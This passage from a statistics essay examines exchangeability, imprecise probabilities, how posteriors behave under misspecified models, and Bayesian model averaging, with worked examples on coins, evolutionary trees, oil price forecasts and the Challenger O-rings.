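De Finetti's writings give the weakest support for treating exchangeability as an approximation. In a 1938 paper he treated it as a limiting case, in which a person sees no relevant difference among the events, and he developed a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, for cases such as the tosses of two coins that merely look alike. That makes full exchangeability an extreme opinion, but it does not follow that someone may adopt it as a working approximation and withdraw it later. Gelman and Hennig, rather than de Finetti, say that a judgement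 of exchangeability will hardly ever match anyone's beliefs precisely.

### A sequence that alternates

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and a person judges the results exchangeable before it starts. Their F is uniform, so they consider every long-run proportion of 1s equally likely. The machine then prints 100 results that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, ending with a 1.

With a uniform F, the probability that the next result is a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of results so far plus two. After 100 results this is 51/102, or 1/2. The person would give the same probability if the machine had printed fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s, because only the count matters. In the 100 trials, they never gave the result that came next a probability above 1/2. They gave each 0 exactly 1/2 and each 1 less than that, rising from 1/3 on the second trial to 50/101 on the hundredth. Meanwhile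 they have become surer about θ, whose standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.05 around a mean of 1/2. More data of the same kind will make them surer still that the machine behaves like a fair coin.

Other choices of F don't help, because under every exchangeable opinion, reordering the results doesn't change their probability. To learn the pattern, a person must start by giving 0, 1, 0, 1 a higher probability than 0, 0, 1, 1, though the difference can be tiny. The table compares the person with the exchangeable opinion to one who holds the same opinion but sets aside a probability of one in a million for strict alternation starting with 0. The last column is for someone who thinks each result may depend on the one before, with one unknown rate for what follows a 0 and another for what follows a 1, each with a uniform prior.

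| Alternating results seen | Probability of 0 next: exchangeable | Exchangeable except for one in a million on alternation | Result may depend on the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.898 | 0.909 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.9999 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.0000 | 0.980 |

Before the machine started, an interviewer who asked the first two people for their probabilities could have told them apart only if they answered to six decimal places. After thirty results, one is practically certain of what comes next and the other gives it a probability of about one half. So even if exchangeability approximates someone's initial opinion very well, it may be useless as a guide to what they should think after a surprising run.

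### What someone does who then drops exchangeability

Any real analyst who saw those 100 results would stop treating them as exchangeable. One can describe this as correcting a badly stated belief. Suppose someone had asked the analyst beforehand what the fair price would be, after 100 alternating results, for a ticket that pays $1 if the next result is a 0. Few people would have said 50 cents. If the analyst would have said 95 cents, their opinion was never exchangeable, and the uniform prior with a binomial family recorded it poorly. On this account, the analyst reflected enough only after seeing the results, which fits de Finetti's theory well. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld, de Finetti and Savage agreed in a 1962 paper that nobody really accepts all the bets the theory demands, and that the theory describes what a person would do after adequate reflection.

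This account relies on what the analyst would have said, which can be hard to know. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 results, and nobody has an opinion about each one. Alternation is one of the first patterns anyone would think of, so it is easy to believe that the analyst had an opinion about it all along. If the analyst noticed an obscure pattern only after hours of studying the printout, it is hard to tell an old belief from a new one. Lindley's advice to ask what one would have thought without the data helps only if people can answer honestly.

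Gelman and Hennig give the other answer, that a subjective Bayesian who has judged a sequence exchangeable cannot drop that judgement later, whatever the data, and that adjusting the prior after seeing the data violates coherence. Their example is a run of twenty 0s, then twenty 1s, then ten more 0s. Someone who judged the sequence exchangeable and began with a uniform prior must give a 1 on the next trial a probability of 21/52, or about 0.40, although another long run of 0s seems to be under way. Gelman and Hennig call this a major problem, because subjective Bayesians rely on de Finetti's theorem, and therefore on exchangeability, to justify their use of parameters and sampling models.

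One can express the violation in terms of bets. At the start, the exchangeable analyst sells for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if result 101 is a 0. The sale is cancelled unless the first 100 results alternate. If they do alternate, the analyst then values the ticket at 98 cents and buys it back at that price, losing 48 cents. An opponent who knew all this in advance could add a small side bet on alternation to guarantee that the analyst lost something, however little, even if the results did not alternate.

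But the opponent needs to know in advance that the analyst will switch, and an analyst who is taken by surprise has no plan for anyone to exploit. Goldstein limits the betting argument for conditioning in a similar way. The argument excludes other rules for changing one's probabilities that depend only on present beliefs and the quantities in the model. It does not show that beliefs should change by conditioning, and he mentions that they may change in some other way when data lead someone to reject their model. The analyst no longer changes their mind only by conditioning, but is still coherent at any one time. The same is true of someone who follows Lindley's advice and adds a hypothesis. Gelman and Hennig use "coherence" for both requirements.

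The first answer fits an analyst who thought about the machine but wrote their opinion down carelessly. In applied work, the second is usually closer to the truth. Most analysts treat their observations as exchangeable because the software does, without first having formed an opinion about their order.

Gelman and Hennig do not claim that anyone can do without such assumptions. To learn about future observations from past ones, an analyst has to treat them all as in some way instances of the same process, and frequentists assume independence for the same reason. Gelman and Hennig object that de Finetti's followers, who idealise like everyone else, have no permitted way to withdraw the idealisation later. They cite the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote in 1982 about calibration, the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Dawid suggested that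 a badly calibrated Bayesian might do well to adjust their future priors, even if doing so violates coherence.

The alternating machine shows how easily one can miss bad calibration. Over all 100 trials, the exchangeable person gave 1s an average probability of 0.49, and half of the results were 1s, so the forecasts look well calibrated. But the average was 0.48 on the even-numbered trials, where every result was a 1, and 0.50 on the odd-numbered trials, where none was. An analyst who suspects that order matters has to check the forecasts separately for the subsets in which it might, such as mornings and afternoons or successive batches of reagent. It is better still to think of these subsets beforehand and give a little probability to the possibility that each one differs, as the person with one in a million did.

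De Finetti's account of the theory weakens the case for holding an analyst to the original judgement. If the coherent agent is a fictitious stand-in for someone with vaguer opinions, that person can stop using the stand-in when its conclusions no longer resemble anything they would think. Goldstein, who favours specifying beliefs only in part, reasons this way. He regards a Bayesian analysis as a model of a person's reasoning, and says that treating its results as the person's actual conclusions is the same mistake as confusing a climate model with the climate.

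### Savage and the critics who wanted ranges

Some of de Finetti's and Savage's allies thought that a person with vague opinions should state a range of probabilities. In 1961 Cedric Smith, a statistician at University College London, proposed that people give an event a lower probability, below which they would buy a ticket on it, and an upper probability, above which they would sell one. Between the two they may decline to bet. For example, someone might say only that sun is between two and four times as probable as rain. If those are the only possibilities, their probability of sun lies between 0.67 and 0.80.

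In the same year the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published a problem that many thoughtful people answer in a way no single probability can explain. One third of the chips in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, which implies a probability below 1/3 for black. Most also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which implies a probability above 1/3 for black. Ellsberg reported that when he tested Savage in February 1958, Savage deliberately violated his own axioms. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found no sign in Savage's papers at Yale that Savage ever denied this.

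De Finetti and Savage replied to Smith in their 1962 paper. On page 139 they imagine 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100 (Vicig and Seidenfeld have updated the currency). Another 100 tickets, at the same prices, pay €100 each if it does not happen. Someone whose probability is 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it, and gains €3,581 if the event happens and €981 if it does not. Someone whose probability is a range from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and gains €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in either case.

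Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the example. De Finetti and Savage assumed that a person whose probability is a range considers each ticket separately and refuses it if its price falls inside the range. But such a person can see that one set of tickets pays more than another in every case, and will choose the better set. The seller is also incoherent, since anyone who buys the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind makes a sure profit of €2,450, even with no opinion about the event. I think this reply succeeds, and that the example shows only that people whose probabilities are ranges should not judge bets one at a time.

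De Finetti and Savage also argued more generally that a range of probabilities reports incomplete knowledge of an opinion and is not a new kind of opinion. Someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can't work out its area, but the triangle has one. De Finetti repeated the point in the appendix to *Theory of Probability*. For example, a person who gives rain a probability of 0.6 on Saturday and 0.7 on Sunday is so far committed only to a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 for rain on both days. De Finetti would say that the first two numbers do not settle the third, but he would deny that this makes the third indeterminate. The triangle analogy assumes that a person always has an exact opinion, even before anyone measures it, and Smith's supporters doubt this.

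Savage doubted it too. In a letter of September 1961, reproduced on page 130 of the joint paper, he told de Finetti that their draft seemed to imply that enough effort would always remove imprecision. This did not match his experience. For example, he could judge the chance of total war in the near future only very roughly. On page 142 de Finetti and Savage compare an undecided person to a group whose members disagree, which Zappia considers a significant concession to Smith. But Savage also complained, in February 1962, that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness" they were meant to relieve. In June 1963 he told the economist William Fellner, another of the critics, that he made more realistic assumptions in practice but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them. In April 1964 he wrote to de Finetti that it seemed somewhat exaggerated to claim, as they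 had jointly, that anyone who acts without a prior distribution risks unnecessary loss.

Ranges deal with the vagueness that de Finetti described in 1931, but they do much less for someone whose model has the wrong structure. Suppose a person watching the alternating machine replaces the uniform prior with every beta prior whose two parameters add up to 2. Before the first result, their probability for a 1 ranges from 0 to 1. After 100 alternating results, it ranges from 50/102 to 52/102, or about 0.49 to 0.51. Every prior in the set is exchangeable, so all of them lead to the same mistake. The person could learn the pattern only if someone thought to include opinions in which order matters.

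## What Bayes' theorem does when every candidate model is false

The person who watched the alternating machine became more certain with every result that it behaved like a fair coin, because their sampling model contained no candidate that better fit a sequence in which half the results were 1s. Statisticians have proved that a wide range of misspecified models behave similarly. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the candidates closest to the process that produced the data, even if the closest candidate is poor.

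### How close a false model is

"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a process produces each outcome x with probability q(x), and a candidate model gives it probability p(x). The divergence of the candidate from the process is

D = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes (for measurements, an integral replaces it) and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the candidate rules out something that the process can produce. For a fair coin and a candidate that gives heads a probability of θ, it equals ½ log(0.5/θ) + ½ log(0.5/(1 − θ)), which is 0.087 for θ = 0.3 and 0.020 for either 0.4 or 0.6. A follower of de Finetti, who would not speak of a coin's true probability, can take q to be the proportions in a very long run of tosses.

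Each observation x multiplies the odds on candidate a against candidate b by p_a(x)/p_b(x), which adds the logarithm of this ratio to the log odds. The average amount added, over the outcomes the process produces, is D_b − D_a, because q(x) cancels. After n independent observations, the log odds have therefore grown by roughly n(D_b − D_a). Even a tiny difference in divergence eventually gives the closer candidate nearly all the probability.

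Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Only the true value qualifies if the model is right, but several values can qualify if it is wrong, and the posterior then need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single value and showed that exponential models, which include the binomial and normal families, behave well under mild assumptions.

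Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and derived how fast the posterior concentrates around the closest candidate. They assume that the observations are independent and come from one process. At least one candidate must have a finite divergence. If every candidate ruled out an outcome that then occurred, the denominator in Bayes' theorem would be zero and there would be no posterior. The prior must also put some probability near the closest candidate, and the candidates must not be so varied that distant ones can match a sample by chance.

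### A fair coin and two false rates

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but allows only two rates of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, and considers them equally likely. The coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Each head doubles the odds on 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, so the odds on 0.6 are now

(0.6/0.3)^50 × (0.4/0.7)^50 = (0.24/0.21)^50 ≈ 794 to 1.

The divergences give the same figure, since 100 × (0.08718 − 0.02041) = 6.677 and e^6.677 is about 794. The value 0.6 has a posterior probability of 0.9987.

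This person is right that 0.6 describes the coin better than 0.3 does. But they now consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and they will lose 10 cents on average on each ticket they buy at that price. They are still coherent, since no loss is certain.

More tosses make the false conclusion more dependable. After 100 tosses, 0.3 comes out ahead only if there are 44 heads or fewer, which has a probability of 0.14. After 1,000 tosses it takes 446 heads or fewer, and the probability is below 0.001. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the general point that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally cannot fix a misspecified sampling model.

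### Two rates that are equally wrong

Now suppose the person allows only 0.4 and 0.6. These have the same divergence from a fair coin, so the data contain no information for or against either. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, which makes the odds

1.5^(heads − tails).

If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, heads outnumber tails by 10 and the odds favor 0.6 over 0.4 by about 58 to 1. With 45 heads, the same odds favor 0.4. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven in 37% of such experiments.

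A longer experiment tends to move the odds further from even. The proportion of heads approaches one half, but the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, used the same example and calculated how often both rates keep a posterior probability above 1%. The last two figures in the final column are theirs.

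| Tosses | Standard deviation of heads minus tails | Odds when the excess is that large | Chance that both rates keep more than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 8.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 | 0.9% |

If two people each toss their own fair coin a million times, both will almost certainly end up sure of a rate, and half the time they will be sure of different rates. If they never stop tossing, neither will settle on one rate permanently, because the difference between the numbers of heads and tails is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. The same person will be nearly certain of 0.6 at one time and of 0.4 at another. Gelman and Shalizi mention that a posterior may alternate for ever between equally close candidates.

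Exact ties are rare, but a near tie can cause similar trouble for thousands of tosses. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which has a smaller divergence of 0.013, so with enough tosses nearly all the probability must go to 0.42. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse candidate, 0.6, still has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments. The chance of this exceeds 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The problem arises because the two rates lie on opposite sides of one half. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, which are both below one half, the better rate came out ahead.

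### An interval with the wrong width

Most analysts estimate a quantity and report an interval for it, and this can also go wrong. Suppose a laboratory measures something n times, and the analyst uses a normal sampling model with unknown mean θ, variance fixed at 1, and a flat prior on θ. The posterior is then normal, centred at the average of the measurements with standard deviation 1/√n, so the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n.

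If the measurements have a variance of 4, their average has a standard deviation of 2/√n across experiments. The interval contains the true mean only when the average falls within 0.98 standard deviations of that mean, which happens with probability 0.67. The interval therefore misses the mean in about one experiment in three, rather than the one in twenty the analyst expects. With 10,000 measurements the interval is a tenth as wide as with 100, but it still contains the mean only 67% of the time.

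Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use this model to show that the coverage can be almost anything.

| True variance (the analyst assumes 1) | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |

Poor coverage makes a posterior a poor guide to action, even if, as a subjective Bayesian can object, it describes one person's opinion about one data set and was never meant to guarantee a success rate over many. An analyst who holds the opinion that the posterior describes should be willing to stake $19 against $1 that the mean lies in the interval, and a very long further run of measurements could settle the bet. At a coverage of 67%, the analyst would lose about $5.50 per bet on average.

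The two widths differ because the posterior width depends on the variance the analyst assumed, not on the actual scatter of the measurements. For one measurement x, the logarithm of the likelihood is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Its slope as θ changes, called the score, is x − θ. Its curvature, meaning minus the second derivative, is 1 because the analyst chose a variance of 1. The curvatures of n measurements add up to n, and the posterior variance is the inverse of this total, 1/n.

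The estimate is the value of θ at which the scores add up to zero. How much it varies from sample to sample depends on the variance of the scores, which is 4 here.

More generally, let θ* be the closest false model, H the average curvature there and J the variance of the score. The scores at θ* add up to some total S, which has a mean of zero and a variance of nJ. Moving θ away from θ* reduces the total by about nH per unit, so the scores add up to zero at a distance of S/(nH). The variance of this distance is nJ/(nH)², or J/(nH²). When there are several parameters, H and J are matrices, and

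posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹ / n,

sampling covariance ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

The second expression is the sandwich formula, in which J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the sampling model is right, J equals H, the formula reduces to H⁻¹, and the two widths agree. J equals H because the probabilities in each member of the family must add up to 1, but the equality holds only when the data come from that member. In the laboratory H is 1 and J is 4, so the sampling variance is four times the posterior variance.

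Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model still approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate with covariance H⁻¹/n. It therefore has the right centre for estimating the closest false model, but generally the wrong width. The theory predicts actual coverage well. In another model with the wrong scale, *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) derives a coverage of about 56% for the nominal 95% interval and finds 55% in simulations.

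The error can also make a person too cautious. If every batch of ten seeds has the merchant's mixture of five dead seeds and five that germinate with probability 0.6, the number of seedlings per batch has a variance of 1.2, while a binomial model with a rate of 0.3 implies 2.1. After many batches, a gardener's 95% interval from the binomial model will cover the average germination rate about 99% of the time.

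### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian programs often give suspiciously high posterior probabilities to evolutionary trees, which biologists infer from DNA to show which species share more recent ancestors. The first such analysis, in the 1990s, gave a tree of five species of great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. So many groupings of species now have a probability of 100% that biologists commonly print only the lower figures. Yet different assumptions about how DNA evolves can lead to conflicting trees for the same data, sometimes with very strong support for each.

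Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species on a star tree, in which all four branches meet at a single point. They compared the three possible trees that join the species in pairs. By symmetry, all three are equally wrong. In the simulation some sites evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed the same rate at every site. Because of this wrong assumption, the best-fitting length of each tree's internal branch was about 0.010 changes per site instead of zero. The trees therefore made different predictions, just as the rates of 0.4 and 0.6 did for the coin.

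With 1,000 sites, one tree had a posterior probability above 99% in 8% of the 1,000 simulated data sets. As Yang and Zhu lengthened the sequences, this share rose to 45%, 77%, 92% and finally 97%. In the limit, each of the three trees should have all the probability in a third of the data sets. In a simpler case with three species and the right evolutionary assumptions, the probabilities varied between data sets, neither settling at one third each nor all going to 0 or 1.

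For a more realistic test, they simulated DNA on one of the three trees, with a very short internal branch of 0.002 changes per site. The model with the true tree was now slightly less wrong than the models with the other two.

| Sites | True tree has a posterior below 1% | A wrong tree has a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
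| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Over part of this range, more data made a confident mistake more likely, so a biologist who took the posterior at face value would have been worse off with 10,000 sites than with 1,000.

Lewis (2026), in lecture slides on phylogenetics, compares the problem to a coin analysis that gives a fair coin zero prior probability, and describes a prior that gives the star tree some probability. Yang and Zhu accept that this resolves the original paradox but object that star trees may be biologically implausible. The prior also would not fix their four-species simulation. Each paired tree becomes the star tree when its internal branch has length zero. Under the wrong assumption about rates, a length of 0.010 fits better than zero, so with enough data the star tree's posterior probability would fall towards zero, although it is the true tree.

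Yang and Zhu also consider the objection that the method is sound and the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. They answer that biologists have spent three decades developing elaborate models of DNA evolution, and that extreme sensitivity to the remaining errors is undesirable in any method. I find this convincing as a point about practice. The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help someone who can't write down the true model.

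Later studies have found the same overconfidence elsewhere. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined an influential comparison of nine models of the American economy, in which one model had a posterior probability of 0.99. They made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original data, to see how the results might have varied. In 35% of these, some model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five. They found similar instability in a brain-imaging study that had seemed to establish with certainty where sound signals enter a network of three regions.

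Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log odds for two regression models. It is larger when the models approximate the process in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the noise in the data. The first condition matches the coin example, where 0.4 was too low and 0.6 was too high. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* reports that MrBayes, a widely used Bayesian program for inferring evolutionary trees, overestimated support on simulated sequences even with its most general settings.

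### When misspecification does little harm

Gelman and Shalizi write that the effect of misspecification on the quantities a scientist cares about can range "from non-existent to profound". The effect depends mainly on whether the closest false model is right about what the analyst wants to know.

In the laboratory example, the model was right about the mean and wrong only about the uncertainty, and the same holds for the mixed seeds. The closest binomial distribution has a rate of 0.3, so a gardener who wants to know how many seedlings to expect from a hundred batches will get the right answer, 300. The model would still mislead someone who needs six seedlings from a single batch, because the mixture can never produce six. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper gives a more general case, in which an analyst who estimates a curve relating two quantities, and wrongly assumes normal errors,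 can still recover the curve with enough data.

The model closest to the truth in the Kullback-Leibler sense can also be a poor description of the data. The divergence uses the logarithm of the probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few outcomes to which a model gives almost no probability can outweigh all the others. Jewson stresses that this makes the closest false model sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the assumed distribution. Suppose that 99% of an instrument's readings scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, and that a recording fault turns the other 1% into 100. The closest normal distribution with a variance of 1 then has a mean of 1, although neither group of readings is centred there. After 10,000 readings the posterior standard deviation is 0.01, so the analyst is practically certain that the mean is not 0. That is correct for the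 average of all recorded readings, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the instrument normally shows.

The posterior may need many observations to concentrate on the closest false model, even when that model would serve well, as Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found in a regression experiment.

### The same posterior from good and bad fits

The posterior does not measure how well any candidate fits the data. For the person who allows only 0.4 and 0.6, 30 heads in 50 tosses, a perfect match for 0.6, give odds of 58 to 1 in favor of 0.6. They would reach the same posterior after 500,005 heads in a million tosses, because heads again outnumber tails by ten, although neither rate could plausibly produce such an even split. The person who allows 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.6 a posterior probability of 0.9988 after 21 heads in 35 tosses, which is exactly 60%, and 0.9987 after 50 heads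 in 100. In the laboratory, a hundred measurements that agree to three decimal places and a hundred scattered over fifty units lead to the same posterior for the mean if their averages are equal.

The posterior alone therefore does not show, in any of these cases, that every candidate is false. The odds between two candidates depend on the difference between their divergences, so divergences of 0 and 0.067 have the same effect on average as 0.020 and 0.087. The best candidate's divergence from the process affects only p(y), the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which cancels when comparing two candidates. Box later based his checks on p(y).

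A person with a misspecified model also doesn't expect to need a warning. Gelman and Shalizi point out that under general conditions such a person gives zero prior probability to all the data sets that would keep them from converging on the truth. Someone who allows only 0.4 and 0.6 is certain before the first toss that the proportion of heads will settle at one of those rates. They therefore expect their posterior to concentrate on one of the two, as it does when their probability for 0.6 reaches 0.98.

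## Adding more models and a hypothesis for "something else"

The person who allowed a coin only the rates 0.4 and 0.6 could have avoided false certainty by adding 0.5 to the list. A Bayesian who doubts a whole model can likewise write down several models, give each a prior probability, update those probabilities with the data, and base predictions on all the models together. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, traces the idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who began publishing on it in 1919.

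### How the averaging works

Each model M_k on the list has its own parameters θ_k and its own prior for them. Its marginal likelihood is

p(y|M_k) = ∫ p(y|θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k|M_k) dθ_k,

which is the model's predictive distribution evaluated at the data that occurred. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability of the model:

p(M_k|y) = p(y|M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y|M_j) p(M_j).

To predict a quantity Δ that has the same meaning in every model, one averages the models' separate predictions, with these probabilities as weights:

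p(Δ|y) = Σ_k p(Δ|M_k, y) p(M_k|y).

A gardener who has heard that the merchant sometimes mixes packets might give a probability of 0.9 to the binomial model with its Beta(4,16) prior, and 0.1 to a model in which five of every ten seeds are dead and the others germinate with probability 0.6. Suppose three of ten seeds germinate. The marginal likelihoods are 0.170 for the binomial model and 0.346 for the mixed-packet model, so the probability of mixed packets rises from 0.10 to 0.18. For a second tray filled in the same way, the probability of six or more seedlings is 0.029 under the binomial model and zero under the mixed-packet model. The averaged probability is 0.82 × 0.029, or 0.024.

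The weights depend heavily on the priors inside the models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) considers a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is practically flat over that range, so increasing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate. But the increase divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior gives less density to the values that fit.

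### Oil prices and the space shuttle

Averaging can change a conclusion substantially. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, re-examined oil price forecasts that a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University began preparing in 1980. The group ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios and chose one scenario as a plausible middle case. Under that scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied 90% limits of $27 and $51, but the actual price was about $13.

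Draper then averaged over all twelve scenarios. He gave the middle case a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. He weighted the ten models equally and allowed for a random error in each forecast, with a standard deviation that was typically a quarter of the forecast value. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile became $20 to $92, three times as wide as before.

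The actual price was still below the 1st percentile, which was $14. The upper limit rose by $41 and the lower one fell by only $7, so most of the widening was in the wrong direction. Even the most optimistic scenario had an average forecast of $29. Draper argues that people who had seen the wider range would have hedged more, and that $13 was at least no longer ruled out. That is a fair defence, but the improvement came from his judgement about the scenarios, and he had no data to update their probabilities.

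In Draper's other example, Bayes' theorem did supply the weights. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after a joint sealed by rubber O-rings failed. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F. An earlier analysis had used a single logistic curve to relate temperature to the probability of O-ring erosion in a joint. Draper compared six models, which he considered equally probable beforehand. They differed in the shape of the curve and in whether temperature, its square, or leak-test pressure mattered.

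| Model | Posterior probability | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve in temperature | 0.282 | 0.97 |
| Logistic curve in temperature | 0.286 | 0.90 |
| Probit curve in temperature | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Logistic, temperature and leak-test pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| Logistic, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.05 |

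The averaged mean was 0.88, the same as in the earlier analysis, but the 90% interval widened from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1. The first five models fit the earlier flights almost equally well and disagree only at temperatures nobody had tried, so someone who picked the logistic curve for its good fit would have missed the disagreement. Here averaging strengthened the case against launching.

David Spiegelhalter, who opened the discussion of Draper's paper, pointed out that the most probable model need not be the most useful. In Darwin's data on plant heights, he found that a Student's t model with 4 degrees of freedom had the highest posterior probability, but the model with 8 gave conclusions closest to the average over all his candidates. Because large samples put nearly all the probability on one model, he also suggested using a finer list of models for larger samples.

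### Box's fourth model

Box thought that model averaging could not replace model checking, because averaging requires a list of all the possibilities in advance. He imagined an investigator who considers three models and finds posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Unknown to the investigator, a fourth model is, given the data, a thousand times more probable than the other three together.

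| Model | Posterior with three models | Posterior with four |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Third | 0.998 | 0.000998 |
| Fourth | not considered | 0.999 |

The calculation with three models was correct. The third model is 998 times as probable as the first in both columns and, as Leamer observes, the odds between two models never depend on any other model. Box accepts this but thinks it offers little reassurance to an investigator who is about to act on the third model.

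If the investigator would have given the fourth model a prior probability of 0.01, a factor of a thousand requires its marginal likelihood to be 99,000 times the average for the other three. Ratios this large arise easily when a model has missed the structure of the data. For example, sixteen strictly alternating 0s and 1s are about 219,000 times as probable under a model of strict alternation as under the binomial model with a uniform prior.

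Formally, Mattei explains, a model's posterior probability is the probability that the model is true, given the priors and given that one of the listed models is true. Since the list rarely includes a true model, he prefers to read the posterior probability as the probability that the model is the most useful one listed. On this reading, a model with a probability close to 1 may still be of little use, even if it is more useful than the others.

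### Savage and Barnard on the catch-all hypothesis

An investigator could reserve some probability for models that nobody has listed. Savage and the British statistician George Barnard argued about this in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962). Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list, and that someone with more imagination can always propose a new explanation. He preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods, which need not add up to 1. Savage answered that one can always complete the list with a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular data under this hypothesis would be "particularly vague", but he thought the hypothesis itself was usually very improbable.

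His example was the melting point of californium. Asking for it assumes that the metal has one, although it might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. A person can still calculate a posterior distribution for the melting point, given that it exists, without assigning probabilities to the alternatives.

Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny lands heads under the hypothesis "something else", and answered, "We do not know." Without such probabilities, "something else" has no marginal likelihood, and we cannot use Bayes' theorem to update its probability. For example, suppose the gardener with two germination rates now gives 0.2 and 0.3 a prior probability of 0.495 each and "something else" 0.01, and eight of ten seeds germinate.

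| Probability of eight successes under "something else" | Posterior of "something else" | Posterior of the rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 1/11 (every count equally likely) | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The gardener has no basis for choosing a row. If three seeds had germinated instead, the posterior of "something else" could not have exceeded 0.04, whatever probability the gardener chose. Savage's advice is therefore harmless for ordinary results but fails when the results are surprising enough for the gardener to need the catch-all hypothesis.

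Lindley, who was present, called Barnard's point a red herring. He gave the answer he would later give Sprott, that a posterior distribution holds only if there is nothing new. Maurice Bartlett objected that the prior probability of a new hypothesis would then be zero one day and not the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero but some ε. Barnard remarked that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

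Barnard's deeper complaint was about comparing probabilities that rest on different sets of alternatives. Suppose someone considers one set and finds a probability of one third that a penny is fair, then considers another set for a second penny and again finds one third. Barnard saw no reason to act alike in the two cases. Lindley said that a third is a third, and that he would bet at two to one on either. Barnard answered that this made sense only if Lindley knew that the conditions were true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet but said it was not what they were aiming at. It would also be hard to settle, since someone would have to establish whether any of the listed hypotheses was right.

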